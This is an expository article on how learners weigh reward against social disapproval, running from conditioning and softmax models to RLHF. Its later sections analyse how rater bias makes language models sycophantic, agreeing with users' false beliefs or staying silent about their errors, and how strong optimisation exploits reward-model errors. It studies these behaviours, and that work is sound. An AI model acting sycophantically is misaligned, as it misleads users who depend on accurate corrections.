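# Learning when social disapproval conflicts with expected reward

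## Expected reward, social disapproval and how learners use them

Social disapproval is a negative reaction from another person to a choice, such as a scolding, an angry face or a thumbs-down. Human and artificial learners adjust their behaviour in response to it, which usually serves them well because people tend to object to bad choices. But people sometimes object to the better choice. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to check a loan calculation that converts 6% annual interest to 0.6% a month. The assistant correctly answers that the monthly rate should be 0.5%, so the total is wrong. The user, who has already sent the figures to a client, presses thumbs-down and gives no other feedback. If the developer trains the assistant on reactions like this one, the next version may not point out similar errors.

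A junior analyst who corrects a manager's spreadsheet and gets a scowl faces a conflict between expected reward and social disapproval. The analyst can ask why the manager scowled, but a training algorithm typically receives only a number as feedback.

### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning is the study of how a learner finds good actions by trial and error. The learner takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how good the outcome was. It then adjusts its behaviour to get more reward in future. The expected reward of an action is the average reward it produces over many repetitions. The learner's policy is the rule, or set of probabilities, it uses to pick actions.

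Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, explain the standard models with two slot machines. One pays 1 unit on 80% of pulls and otherwise nothing; the other pays 1 unit on 20% of pulls. Their expected rewards are 0.8 and 0.2, but a player who has just sat down knows neither number and has to estimate both from the payouts. A simple account of how the estimates change is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which comes from the psychology of conditioning:

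V ← V + α(r − V)

Here V is the player's current estimate for a machine, r is the reward just received, and α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the reward received minus the reward expected. If the estimate is 0.5, the learning rate is 0.2 and the machine pays 1, the prediction error is 0.5, so the estimate rises by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, to 0.6.

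The learning rate, α, determines how far a single bad outcome can lower a learner's estimate of an option. After several pulls, the latest outcome has weight α in the estimate, the one before it α(1 − α), and the one before that α(1 − α)². At α = 0.9 these weights are 0.9, 0.09 and 0.009, so the last outcome makes up nearly the whole estimate. At α = 0.2 they are 0.2, 0.16 and 0.128, so the learner in effect averages over many outcomes. Lockwood and Klein-Flügge (2020) point out in *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour* that a prediction error can also be social, as when a person expects someone to like them and that person does not. A learner with a very high α could therefore drop a good option after one scowl, even if many people had smiled at it before.

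The estimates still have to produce a choice. Most models use the softmax rule, which for two options A and B reads:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ(V_A − V_B)))

(With more options, the probability of each is proportional to exp(κV).) The parameter κ is the choice sensitivity. At κ = 0, the player ignores the estimates and chooses either option with equal probability. As κ grows, the player chooses the option with the higher estimate more often. A player who has learned the true values of the two machines, which differ by 0.6, chooses the better machine with a probability of about 65% at κ = 1 and about 95% at κ = 5. The size of κ depends on the units of reward, so a κ from a task with rewards in pence is not comparable with one from a task with rewards in pounds. Researchers often write this parameter as β and call it the inverse temperature.

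Softmax learners sometimes choose the worse option through noise alone, so a single choice of the option bystanders approve of is weak evidence that their approval had any effect. An experimenter needs to observe many choices and compare them with choices that nobody judged.

### Disapproval as an outcome, disapproval as information

Nothing in the update rule limits r to money. Hofmans and van den Bos (2022), in *Social learning across adolescence*, define the value of an action as all its benefits minus all its costs, and they count social exclusion among the costs alongside repair bills and physical pain. On this reading a scowl is simply an unpleasant thing that happens. If an option pays 1 unit and always draws a scowl that is as bad, for this learner, as losing 0.3 units, the option is worth 0.7. The learner should still prefer it to an option that pays 0.6 and draws no scowl, and should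 give it up for one that pays 0.8. (Models of this trade-off generally come down to a weighted sum of the two.)

Suppose a player reaches for the left slot machine and a friend who knows the machines shakes her head. Even if the player doesn't mind her disapproval, it is evidence that the left machine pays badly, so it should lower the player's estimate of the payout before they play.

In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) built a theory of teaching on this difference. They call it "reward feedback" when the learner treats a teacher's reaction as a reward to collect or a punishment to avoid, and "value feedback" when the learner treats it as information about how good the action is. In one of their examples, a father scolds his daughter for hoarding her toys and praises her for sharing. If she treats the scolding as a punishment to avoid, hoarding becomes attractive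 again as soon as he leaves the room. But she has a reason to go on sharing without him if she treats the scolding as information, perhaps that sharing leads to lasting friendships, which she has not yet had the chance to discover.

Ho and colleagues also allow that the daughter may come to enjoy sharing for its own sake, whatever she believes about friendship. This change in taste, like a change in belief, persists when her father is absent. If she keeps sharing without him there, an observer can infer that the scolding did more than give her a penalty to avoid, but cannot tell from this alone whether it changed her beliefs or her tastes.

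Social psychology similarly distinguishes normative influence, which works through the wish for acceptance and the fear of rejection, from informational influence, which works through the wish to be right. Hofmans and van den Bos use a restaurant example to show how the two can conflict. A diner has learned that the bisque is the best soup on the menu and still thinks so, but orders a vegetarian soup because the friends at the table are vegetarians. Peng, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *The influence of social feedback on reward learning*, likewise separate social feedback that acts as a reward or punishment in itself from social feedback that helps or hinders learning about money, although a single thumbs-down can do both.

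The distinction determines whether yielding to disapproval is a mistake. If the friends' displeasure would spoil the diner's evening more than the bisque would improve it, the vegetarian soup is the better choice, and calling it a failure to maximise reward ignores the social part of the reward. The diner makes a mistake only by misjudging how much the friends' disapproval would affect the evening, for instance by expecting displeasure from friends who would not have cared.

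When disapproval serves as information, yielding to it is justified only if the rater marks down bad choices more often than good ones. For example, suppose one in ten of an assistant's answers is wrong, and users mark down 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, they mark down 60 wrong ones and 90 right ones, so a thumbs-down raises the chance that an answer was wrong from 10% to 40%. That is useful evidence, even though most of the marked-down answers were right. Now take only the answers in which the assistant tells users that they have made an error. Suppose one in ten of these is also wrong, but users dislike being corrected and mark down 60% of both the right and the wrong ones. The chance that a marked-down answer was wrong stays at 10%. A learner that reads this second kind of thumbs-down as if it were the first makes an error of inference and will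 discard good corrections.

For an artificial learner, the developer decides what counts as reward. If the developer scores each thumbs-down as −1, an assistant that keeps quiet about users' errors may be doing what the algorithm optimises for. The mistake is then the developer's choice of reward. A better learning algorithm would not fix it, and with one the assistant might well learn to keep quiet sooner.

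### How developers train language models on human judgements

Developers accept this risk because ordinary reinforcement learning requires a designer to write down the reward in advance, and nobody knows how to write a formula for "a helpful answer". Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements instead, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The policy here is the language model, which assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt.

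*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements of answers and use them to train a reward model, which predicts how raters would score a new answer. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

*Reinforcement learning with human advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) lists several forms these judgements can take: numbers between −1 and 1, binary marks, words of praise, the labels "correct" and "wrong", and preferences between two attempts. All of them evaluate what the learner did without showing how to correct it. A learner that gets a thumbs-down on the loan answer can't tell whether the user objected to the arithmetic, the tone or the length.

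For language models the usual form is a comparison: a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. Developers commonly fit the reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, whose training loss *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) gives in full. It assumes that

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores. This is the softmax rule with κ set to 1, except that it now describes the rater's choice. Two answers whose scores differ by one unit should split raters about 73 to 27. Training adjusts the scores until these implied probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The reasons behind a choice appear nowhere in the formula. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, agreement raises the score in the same way as accuracy does.

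In the last step the training algorithm samples answers from the language model, scores them with the reward model and shifts probability towards the answers that score well. No human reads most of these answers. The algorithm maximises

average learned reward − (1/β) × KL(policy, starting policy)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those it started with. It is zero when nothing has changed. The parameter β is the optimisation pressure: near zero it holds the model in place, and at high values it lets the model go a long way in pursuit of a high score. (Many papers attach the letter β to the penalty itself, so that a larger β means less movement. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) follows that convention.) Developers need some such limit because a reward model is only an approximation to what people want. A policy that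 optimises it too hard starts to exploit its errors, and the answers get worse while the scores hold up.

RLHF thus makes disapproval part of the reward. The analyst with the scowling manager has to weigh a correct spreadsheet against the manager's annoyance, whereas a language model in RLHF has only the learned reward, which consists of raters' approval and disapproval. The conflict is now between that reward and the answer's actual value to the person who asked.

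Lambert notes that RLHF is now one part of a longer sequence of training methods, which also includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for domains where answers can be checked. A program that checked the loan calculation would reward the answer 0.5% whether or not the user liked it. It would help less in deciding whether an assistant should volunteer a correction or how bluntly to put it, and developers still depend on someone's judgement for such questions.

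### Annotators, users and sycophancy

It matters who judges the answers. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes a standard recipe in which the reward model learns from the pooled comparisons of many crowdworkers. A paid annotator typically works from instructions and judges answers to a question that someone else may have asked. Any error an answer points out is not the annotator's own. A user who reacts in passing usually sees a single answer, has no instructions and may have a personal stake in being right. But users have the advantage of knowing what they needed and often finding out whether the answer worked.

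Developers have used both sources. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, its account of a GPT-4o update it had rolled back, OpenAI (2025) described thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users as an additional reward signal. It said the signal was often useful because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". In the loan example, however, the mistake was in the user's calculation.

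Sycophancy is endorsing a user's stated or implied view when that view conflicts with the facts or with sound judgement. An assistant is not being sycophantic if it agrees with a correct calculation, changes its answer because the user made a good argument, or corrects the user politely. OpenAI used the word more broadly, to cover responses that fuelled anger or encouraged impulsive actions as well as flattery. The narrower definition needs a standard of correctness, so sycophancy is easy to identify in arithmetic but much harder in comments on a poem, for example.

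Whether disapproval improves a learner or only makes it agreeable depends partly on logic and partly on fact. A formal model shows what follows if a learner treats disapproval in a given way, but not that any real learner does. In laboratory experiments with people, the experimenters set the payoffs, so they know which option is better and can measure how much a participant gives up to avoid an angry face. However, the face is often a photograph and the sums are small. When people train an artificial agent, researchers know exactly how the agent learns, so they can study how the trainers use praise and blame. With language models, researchers can vary the ratings and hold the rest of the training fixed, so they can attribute changes in the answers to the raters. Deployed chatbots have real users with something at stake, but it is harder to establish why a chatbot's behaviour changed, because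 companies tend to change several parts of a system at once and publish only some of the results.

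## Models of a learner that weighs reward against disapproval

### The weighted-sum model

The simplest model of the conflict puts a price on disapproval and subtracts it from the payoff:

value = expected reward − w × probability of disapproval

The disapproval weight, w, is the number of units of reward the learner would give up to avoid one instance of disapproval that was otherwise certain. Suppose option A gives 6 units on average and people disapprove of it 80% of the time, while option B gives 4 and people disapprove of it 10% of the time. Then A is worth 6 − 0.8w and B is worth 4 − 0.1w. B gives 2 fewer units of reward but lowers the chance of disapproval by 70 percentage points, so the options are equal at w = 2/0.7, or about 2.86. At w = 4, A is worth 2.8 and B is worth 3.6, and the learner chooses B 69% of the time under the softmax rule with κ = 1. Under the same rule, a learner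 who doesn't mind disapproval (w = 0) chooses B 12% of the time.

An experimenter can't infer w from a single percentage like this, because κ affects it too. Suppose someone picks A 88% of the time in private and 73% of the time in front of others. A disapproval weight of about 1.4 would produce that drop, but so would a fall in κ from 1 to 0.5 with w still at zero, if the audience only made the person careless. The experimenter can distinguish these explanations by adding a pair in which the option paying 6 draws disapproval 10% of the time and the option paying 4 draws it 80% of the time. Someone with a disapproval weight of 1.4 picks the higher-paying option more often in public than in private (95% against 88%), whereas a careless person picks it less often (73%).

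*Neurocomputational mechanisms at play when weighing concerns for extrinsic rewards, moral values* (Qu, Météreau and colleagues, 2019) fitted a model of this kind to real choices. Men in a brain scanner could earn €1 to €8 by letting the experimenters send €4 to €32 to an organisation the men disliked. The researchers estimated how strongly each amount affected each man's choices, and defined the value of an offer as his weighted earnings minus the weighted donation. The men rejected 62% of the offers in private and 69% when an observer could see their answers. Being observed made them more sensitive to the size of the donation but had no detectable effect on their sensitivity to their own earnings.

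The men plausibly expected to look worse the more money they sent to a bad cause. If so, the weighted sum needs a term for the severity of disapproval as well as its probability. But the evidence is weak because the comparison included only 17 men. The observer also only watched them, so the experiment measured concern about disapproval, not the effect of receiving it.

The weighted sum also assumes that a large enough payoff can compensate for any amount of disapproval. (A designer who rejects that assumption can treat disapproval as a constraint and cap it at some rate.)

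A real learner has to discover the 6 and the 80% from experience. It could keep separate estimates of payoff and disapproval and update each with the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Or it could subtract w from the payoff whenever someone objects and keep one running estimate of the result. With the same learning rate and matching starting estimates, both methods give A the same value at every step. But when the audience leaves, only the learner with separate estimates can drop the disapproval term and go straight back to A. The other has only the figure 2.8 and cannot tell how much of it was payoff.

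### The information model

In the information model, disapproval costs the learner nothing and only changes its beliefs. Suppose a rater disapproves of 80% of bad choices and 20% of good ones, and the learner starts out thinking that A is as likely to be bad as good. After one disapproval, Bayes' rule gives

P(A is bad) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.80

Each disapproval multiplies the odds that A is bad by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Two disapprovals raise the odds from 1:1 to 16:1, a probability of 0.94. A lack of objection is also evidence, and a single instance lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.20. If the rater objects to good and bad choices equally often, like the users who disliked any correction, disapproval leaves the odds unchanged.

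The figure of 0.94 holds only if the two disapprovals are independent. If the second colleague scowls only because the first did, the learner has received one piece of evidence and should stay at 0.80.

How much disapproval should change a learner's choice depends on what the learner already knows. Suppose option A gives a reward of 6 if it is good and 1 if it is bad. A newcomer who considers both equally likely values A at 3.5. One disapproval lowers this to 2, so the newcomer should switch to an alternative that reliably gives 3. A learner who has chosen A many times and is 99% sure that it is good should hardly react, because the same disapproval raises the chance that A is bad only from 1% to about 4%, and A is still worth 5.8. In the weighted-sum model, by contrast, each disapproval lowers the value of choosing A even for a learner who knows exactly what reward it gives.

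Some evidence suggests that people interpret punishment as a message. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment that communicates something to be as effective as a harmful one. A learner who only considered the harm from a punishment would have no reason to respond to a harmless one. However, people's expectations about which punishments work could be wrong.

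### Where a social signal can enter

A social signal could also alter the starting estimate, the reward or the learning rate in the Rescorla–Wagner rule. The learner would then use the signal without incurring a penalty or applying Bayes' rule.

Biele, Rieskamp and colleagues (2011), in *The Neural Basis of Following Advice*, compared the starting estimate with the reward. Their 21 participants each chose 168 times among four decks of cards, two identical good ones and two identical bad ones. Beforehand, each participant received one recommendation from an earlier player whose pay depended partly on the participant's results. Since every deck had a twin, the researchers measured the effect of the advice by comparing how often participants chose the recommended deck and its twin. They chose the recommended deck 41.5% of the time and the twin 21.5% of the time, and the gap lasted throughout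 the experiment.

In what the researchers call the prior model, advice raises the starting estimate of the recommended deck and does nothing afterwards. In their outcome-bonus model, the learner adds a constant bonus b to every payoff from that deck, good or bad:

V ← V + α(r + b − V)

These models make different predictions about how long the advice matters. As Zhang, Lengersdorff and colleagues (2020) show in *Using reinforcement learning models in social neuroscience*, each update multiplies the influence of a starting estimate by 1 − α. At α = 0.2, the estimate has about 11% of its original influence after the learner has chosen the option ten times. An outcome bonus doesn't fade, because the learner receives it again with every payoff.

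The lasting preference in the card game is therefore evidence for the outcome bonus. By one standard measure of fit, Biele and colleagues found the outcome-bonus model about 40 times more likely than a model with no social influence. A model with both the bonus and a raised starting estimate was about 30 times more likely than the model with no social influence. The combined model ranked first on another measure. Removing the bonus from the combined model worsened the fit more than removing the raised starting estimate did.

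In simulations, Biele and colleagues found that the outcome-bonus learner usually earned more than the prior learner, even when half the advice was bad. Although it went on overvaluing a deck after a hundred draws, this bias helped when the advice was good, because it kept steering the learner towards a good deck. Bad advice often did more harm to the prior learner, which avoided better options until it had unlearned its false expectation. The outcome-bonus learner did worse when the decks were hard to tell apart and the bonus was large enough to make a bad deck look better than a good one.

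The equivalent for disapproval would be a fixed deduction from every later payoff of an option that someone once criticised. Suppose a scolding lowers the starting estimate of A from 6 to 2. At α = 0.2, the estimate recovers to about 5.6 if the learner still chooses A ten times. If the scolding instead takes 4 units off every later payoff, the estimate settles at 2. Biele and colleagues tested recommendations, so their results don't show whether criticism works this way.

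A signal that changes the learning rate has a less obvious effect. For instance, a thumbs-down after a gamble might make a player learn more from later losses. Suppose a player at the slot machine that pays 1 unit on 80% of pulls has a learning rate of 0.2 for results better than expected and 0.4 for results worse than expected. The player's estimate then settles around 0.67 instead of 0.8, even though the player has not added a penalty to any payoff. If the rate were 0.4 for both kinds of result, the estimate would still average 0.8 but would fluctuate more.

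Finally, the signal could influence the choice directly without changing the estimates. *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation* (Najar, Bonnet and colleagues, 2020) tested this with participants who watched another player choose between two symbols without seeing what the player won. The influence of watching did not drop off after the participant's next choice, as it should have if watching had affected only that choice. The best-fitting model treated each observed choice as though the chosen symbol had just produced a reward. The result held in experiments with 24, 44 and 302 people.

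However, in experiments with 585 people, Toyokawa and colleagues (2022) found in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* that a direct influence on choice fitted better than a change in the estimates. Their participants saw how many members of a group had picked each option, whereas Najar and colleagues' participants watched a single partner, which may explain the different results. *Social learning dynamically shapes moral decision-making by biasing subjective valuation* (Benistant, Guigon and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the best model of behaviour in a cheating game, learning that others had cheated changed how participants valued their options. The review *A Cognitive Computational Approach to Social and Collective Decision-Making* concludes that more experiments are needed to establish the relative importance of the two routes. All of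 this work concerns advice and example, and disapproval may well affect choice by a different route.

### Avoidance that outlasts its cause

Without another source of information, a learner updates its estimate of an option only when it chooses that option. Suppose that the earlier learner with w = 4 values A at 2.8 and B at 3.6, and that people then stop objecting to A, so that A is now worth 6. With κ = 1, the learner still picks A 31% of the time, so it soon notices the change. If it keeps a separate estimate of the probability of disapproval and updates it with α = 0.2, two choices of A without disapproval lower that estimate from 0.80 to 0.51 and raise the value of A to about 3.95, above B. With κ = 10, however, the learner picks A only about once in 3,000 choices, so it could keep avoiding A for a very long time after the disapproval has stopped.

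Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never again sit on a hot one, or on a cold one either. They showed that ordinary learning from success produces a bias against options that at first look worse than they are. A learner that overrates an option keeps choosing it and discovers the error, but a learner that underrates an option stops choosing it, so the error remains.

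A learner can come to underestimate an option without giving it up completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, describes a learner who draws two payoffs from an option with a true average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If the average of the two is positive, the learner draws ten more, and if it is negative, only one more. A first average of +1 then shrinks, on average, to 1/6, because the ten new draws outweigh the first two, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3. Across many such learners, each of which averages all its draws, the mean final estimate is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with an estimate below zero.

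Denrell also considers learners who apply Bayes' rule and account for the size of their sample. Their beliefs are correct on average, but when payoffs and prior beliefs follow normal distributions, most of these learners end up with estimates below the prior average, offset by a minority with high estimates. So a learner can interpret every disapproval correctly and still be more likely than not to underrate the option.

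The strength of the effect depends on α and κ together. Toyokawa and colleagues use a choice between a safe option that always pays 1 and a risky one that pays 1.5 on average with a standard deviation of 1. In the long run, a softmax learner prefers the worse, safe option if α(κ + 1) is greater than 2. This requires a κ above 9 when α = 0.2, but only above about 1.2 when α = 0.9. Learners who react strongly to the latest outcome (high α) or nearly always choose what currently looks best (high κ) are the most likely to keep choosing the safe option.

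Denrell and March point out that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias but keeps the learner longer with options that really are bad. Copying other people can also reduce the bias. Suppose the learner with κ = 10 copies others in a quarter of its choices, and one person in ten still chooses A. The learner then tries A about once in 40 choices instead of once in 3,000. Toyokawa and colleagues found in simulations that weak copying led many learners away from the safe option, even when most individuals were biased towards it. Strong conformity helped less and sometimes made things worse. With social disapproval, the learner might not even need to try A, because it could see that nobody scowls when someone else chooses A.

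The effects of praise can wear off quickly once the praise stops, even in a learner in which the effects of scolding persist. The learner keeps choosing an option that people praise, so it soon finds out when the praise ends. *Value Internalization* (2024) reports that, in simulated navigation tasks with temporary social rewards, a standard reinforcement learning agent unlearned its goal-directed behaviour once those rewards ended.

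### Added signals that leave the best policy unchanged

Engineers often add extra rewards during training to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping. This can go wrong in a way that resembles the conflict between payoff and disapproval. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) give the example of a simulated bicycle that loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at a goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal, a step forward and a step back together earn −1 + 3 − 1 = 1 point, so the bicycle does best by going round forever. Klassen quotes two researchers whose bicycle agent did this, riding in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

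Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Their learner moves between states, such as positions on a map, and may discount future rewards by a factor γ for each step of delay. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. For a move from s to s′ the learner receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

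Ng and colleagues proved that adding F never changes which policies are best, whatever potentials the designer picks. The reason is easiest to see without discounting (γ = 1), where the extra rewards along any route add up to the potential of the last state minus that of the first, because the potentials in between cancel. All routes from the same start to the same goal therefore gain or lose the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. In the bicycle example, the designer would have to subtract 3 points for each step away from the goal. A step forward and a step back would then total −2 points, as they did originally.

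Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other added signal can make a worse policy come out best in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment. (Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number is also safe.)

Disapproval usually fails this test. In the example with A and B, the learner faces the same two options again whichever it chooses, so a potential-based signal would add the same amount to both. Disapproval instead subtracts 0.8w from A and 0.1w from B. A is still the better choice if w is below 2.86, but only because of the particular payoffs. To pass the test in a task with several states, disapproval would have to be fully offset when the learner returns to its earlier state. A father who scolds his daughter for hoarding toys would need to make it up to her in full when she stops, so that hoarding and then stopping left her neither better nor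 worse off. Someone who scowls at a correction and then forgets about it fails the test because nothing later offsets the scowl. A teacher who frowns at each step away from the solution and smiles equally at each step back comes close to passing.

Passing the test isn't always desirable, because disapproval that passes leaves the best policy for the original reward unchanged, even if that reward was a poor guide. If the daughter gets more pleasure from hoarding than from sharing, a potential-based scolding could help her find the behaviour she likes best sooner, but it couldn't make sharing the better choice for her. Disapproval can correct a learner's goals only if it can change the learner's best policy, which means it can also change that policy for the worse.

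In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) connects the theorem to starting estimates. He compared a learner that receives potential-based rewards with one that doesn't, but whose starting estimates for each state have that state's potential added. Given the same experiences, both make the same updates and, under softmax, choose each action with the same probability. The prior model of advice is similar, but it raises the estimate of one option rather than every option in a state. In both cases the signal changes only the starting estimates, so continued experience can remove its influence.

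That depends on the learner getting the experience. Wiewiora warns that if estimates start too low, the time needed to reach a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. So a signal that leaves the best policy unchanged can still keep a learner from finding it, for the same reason that a cautious learner never returns to A.

### Observations that would separate the models

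Avoiding A after people have disapproved of it is consistent with all of these models. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change something else and see whether the learner still avoids A. The table assumes that A actually gives the higher reward, and that the weighted-sum learner estimates reward and disapproval separately.

| Change | Weighted-sum model | Information model | Deduction from later payoffs |
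| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The learner knows that nobody can see its choice | Returns to A at once | Still avoids A | Still avoids A |
| The experimenter tells the learner the exact payoffs | Still avoids A | Returns to A | Returns to A, then drifts away again |
| The learner has to choose A many times, and nobody objects | Returns to A | Returns to A | Still avoids A |

The last row also gives a test for the hot stove effect. If a few compulsory choices of A end the avoidance, the learner probably just lacked experience with A. If the avoidance continues, the way the learner values A's payoffs has changed.

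A rater who disapproves of everything equally often does little to distinguish the two learners. The information learner ignores such a rater, and the weighted-sum learner loses the same amount on both options, so it chooses as before. A better test uses a rater who, as the learner knows, objects more often to good choices than to bad ones. If this rater scowls at A, a learner that uses Bayes' rule should take the scowl as evidence that A is good and move towards it, while a learner that merely dislikes scowls should move away.

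People may ignore someone who is usually wrong rather than do the opposite of what that person does. In one condition of the experiments by Najar and colleagues, the other player picked the better of two symbols only 20% of the time, so doing the opposite would have been right 80% of the time. The model that best described participants in that condition left out the other player entirely. If people treat a contrary rater the same way, a participant who ignores the rater's scowls could still be using disapproval as information, but less efficiently than Bayes' rule allows.

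## What optimisation does to a bias in raters' judgements

Suppose raters compare an answer that agrees with a mistaken user and an answer that corrects the mistake, and they choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time. How often a language model trained on these choices agrees with mistaken users depends on the raters' preference, how often the model agreed before training, and the optimisation pressure, β. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically why the model's rate of agreement generally won't be about 62%. At high β, a slight preference among raters can produce a model that nearly always agrees.

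### From raters' preferences to the model's answers

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 62% preference corresponds to a difference of 0.5 between two scores. So suppose the reward model gives 1.0 to every answer that agrees with a particular false belief and 0.5 to every answer that corrects it. (Scores of 10.5 and 10.0 would do just as well, because raters' choices determine only the differences.) RLHF's trade-off between score and KL divergence then has an exact solution:

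trained probability of an answer = base probability × exp(β × score) / Z

where the base probability comes from the starting model, or base policy, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training thus multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, and then rescales.

Let the base policy agree with the false belief 40% of the time, and let β = 2. Agreement gets a weight of 0.4 × exp(2) = 2.96 and correction gets 0.6 × exp(1) = 1.63. After training, the model agrees 2.96/(2.96 + 1.63) = 64% of the time. That this is close to 62% is a coincidence, as other values show:

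| Agreement before training | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 52% | 64% | 89% | 99% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 11% | 60% |

Each extra unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by about 1.65, which is also the odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer.

Shapira and colleagues point out that training amplifies agreement very little if the base policy is confident of the facts whatever the user believes. The second row bears this out at low β. At β = 10, however, a model that almost never agreed comes to agree in most of its answers. (Like κ, β depends on the scale of the scores, so a β of 10 may be extreme for one reward model and moderate for another.)

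### Which behaviours grow

Agreement is only one of the behaviours that raters may reward too much. Shapira and colleagues prove a result that covers all of them. Let g be 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Then, for any one prompt,

change in the behaviour's frequency = Cov(g, exp(β × score)) / Z

where the covariance is taken over the base policy's answers. It is positive if answers that show the behaviour tend to have above-average values of exp(β × score). In other words, training increases a behaviour exactly when that behaviour is over-represented among high-scoring answers, and the highest scores count for more as β rises.

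For a yes-or-no behaviour, the covariance equals p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀), where p is the behaviour's frequency under the base policy, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(β × score) among answers with and without it. In the example, agreement rises by 0.4 × 0.6 × (7.39 − 2.72)/4.59 = 0.24, from 40% to 64%.

Answers can also grow longer in the same way. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer answers are over-represented among those raters choose, so reward models can learn length as a proxy for quality. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies similar reasoning to biases that come from the rater's own state, regardless of what the user believes.

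When β is small, the change is approximately β × p(1 − p) × the difference between the two groups' average scores. At β = 0.2, the change in the example is 0.2 × 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.024, a rise of 2.4 percentage points. Weak optimisation therefore increases agreement if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections, which is the mean-gap condition.

Under stronger optimisation the averages can mislead, because the exponential gives great weight to rare high scores. Suppose all corrections score 1, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5%, perhaps some unusually charming ones, score 3. The average agreeing answer scores only 0.15. From a starting point of 40%, training at β = 1 lowers agreement to 32%, but training at β = 2 raises it to 66%. A developer who checked the model after light training would see less sycophancy than before and might wrongly conclude that further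 training was safe. (The reversal can also go the other way, if a few corrections score exceptionally well.)

### How raters' choices produce the gap

The gap comes from what Shapira and colleagues call mixed pairs, in which a rater chooses between an answer that agrees with the user's false belief and one that corrects it. Their mixed-pair bias statistic is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer, averaged over these pairs. If raters choose agreement 62% of the time in every pair, the statistic is ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5. With unlimited data from raters whose choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the statistic equals the gap between the average scores.

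A majority preference for agreement doesn't guarantee a positive gap, because log-odds give a lopsided defeat much more weight than a narrow win. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers are mildly wrong, and raters prefer them to a correction 60% of the time. The other 10% endorse something absurd, and raters prefer them only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs. But the log-odds are 0.41 for the mild answers and −4.60 for the absurd ones, so the weighted average is −0.09. The average agreeing answer therefore scores lower than the average correction, and very weak optimisation slightly reduces agreement.

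This offers little protection in practice, because training can drop the absurd answers and keep the mild ones. If all corrections have the same score and the base policy agrees 40% of the time, the reweighting formula gives 57% agreement at β = 2 and almost no absurd answers. In this example, agreement exceeds the original 40% once β passes about 0.1.

Real raters may not fit the Bradley–Terry formula. The formula requires log-odds to add up, so if raters prefer A to B by 1 and B to C by 1, they have to prefer A to C by 2. Shapira and colleagues construct a set of four answers that breaks this rule. For this set, the mixed-pair statistic is 0.316, which points towards agreement, but the best-fitting reward model scores corrections higher by 0.066. They also prove that the statistic still gives the right direction if it is large enough relative to the reward model's errors. For instance,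 if all preference probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the model's predictions for mixed pairs are off by 2 percentage points on average, any statistic above 0.02/(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.22 is large enough.

Including equal numbers of users from both sides of a dispute in a dataset doesn't remove raters' bias towards agreement. Raters can favour responses that agree with the user, whether the user says that a tax cut will raise revenue or that it won't. The reward model then learns to score agreement highly, whichever view the user holds.

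### Measurements on public reward models

To see how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took questions from benchmarks of trivia and common misconceptions and added a sign of what the user thinks. In some prompts the user tentatively suggests an answer, and in others the user challenges the assistant's first answer. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to put accuracy first. They then scored all 128 answers with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

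For roughly 30–40% of prompts, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected the user. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. It was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. These reward models gave corrections higher scores on most prompts, so optimising a model for their scores should make it less sycophantic on those prompts.

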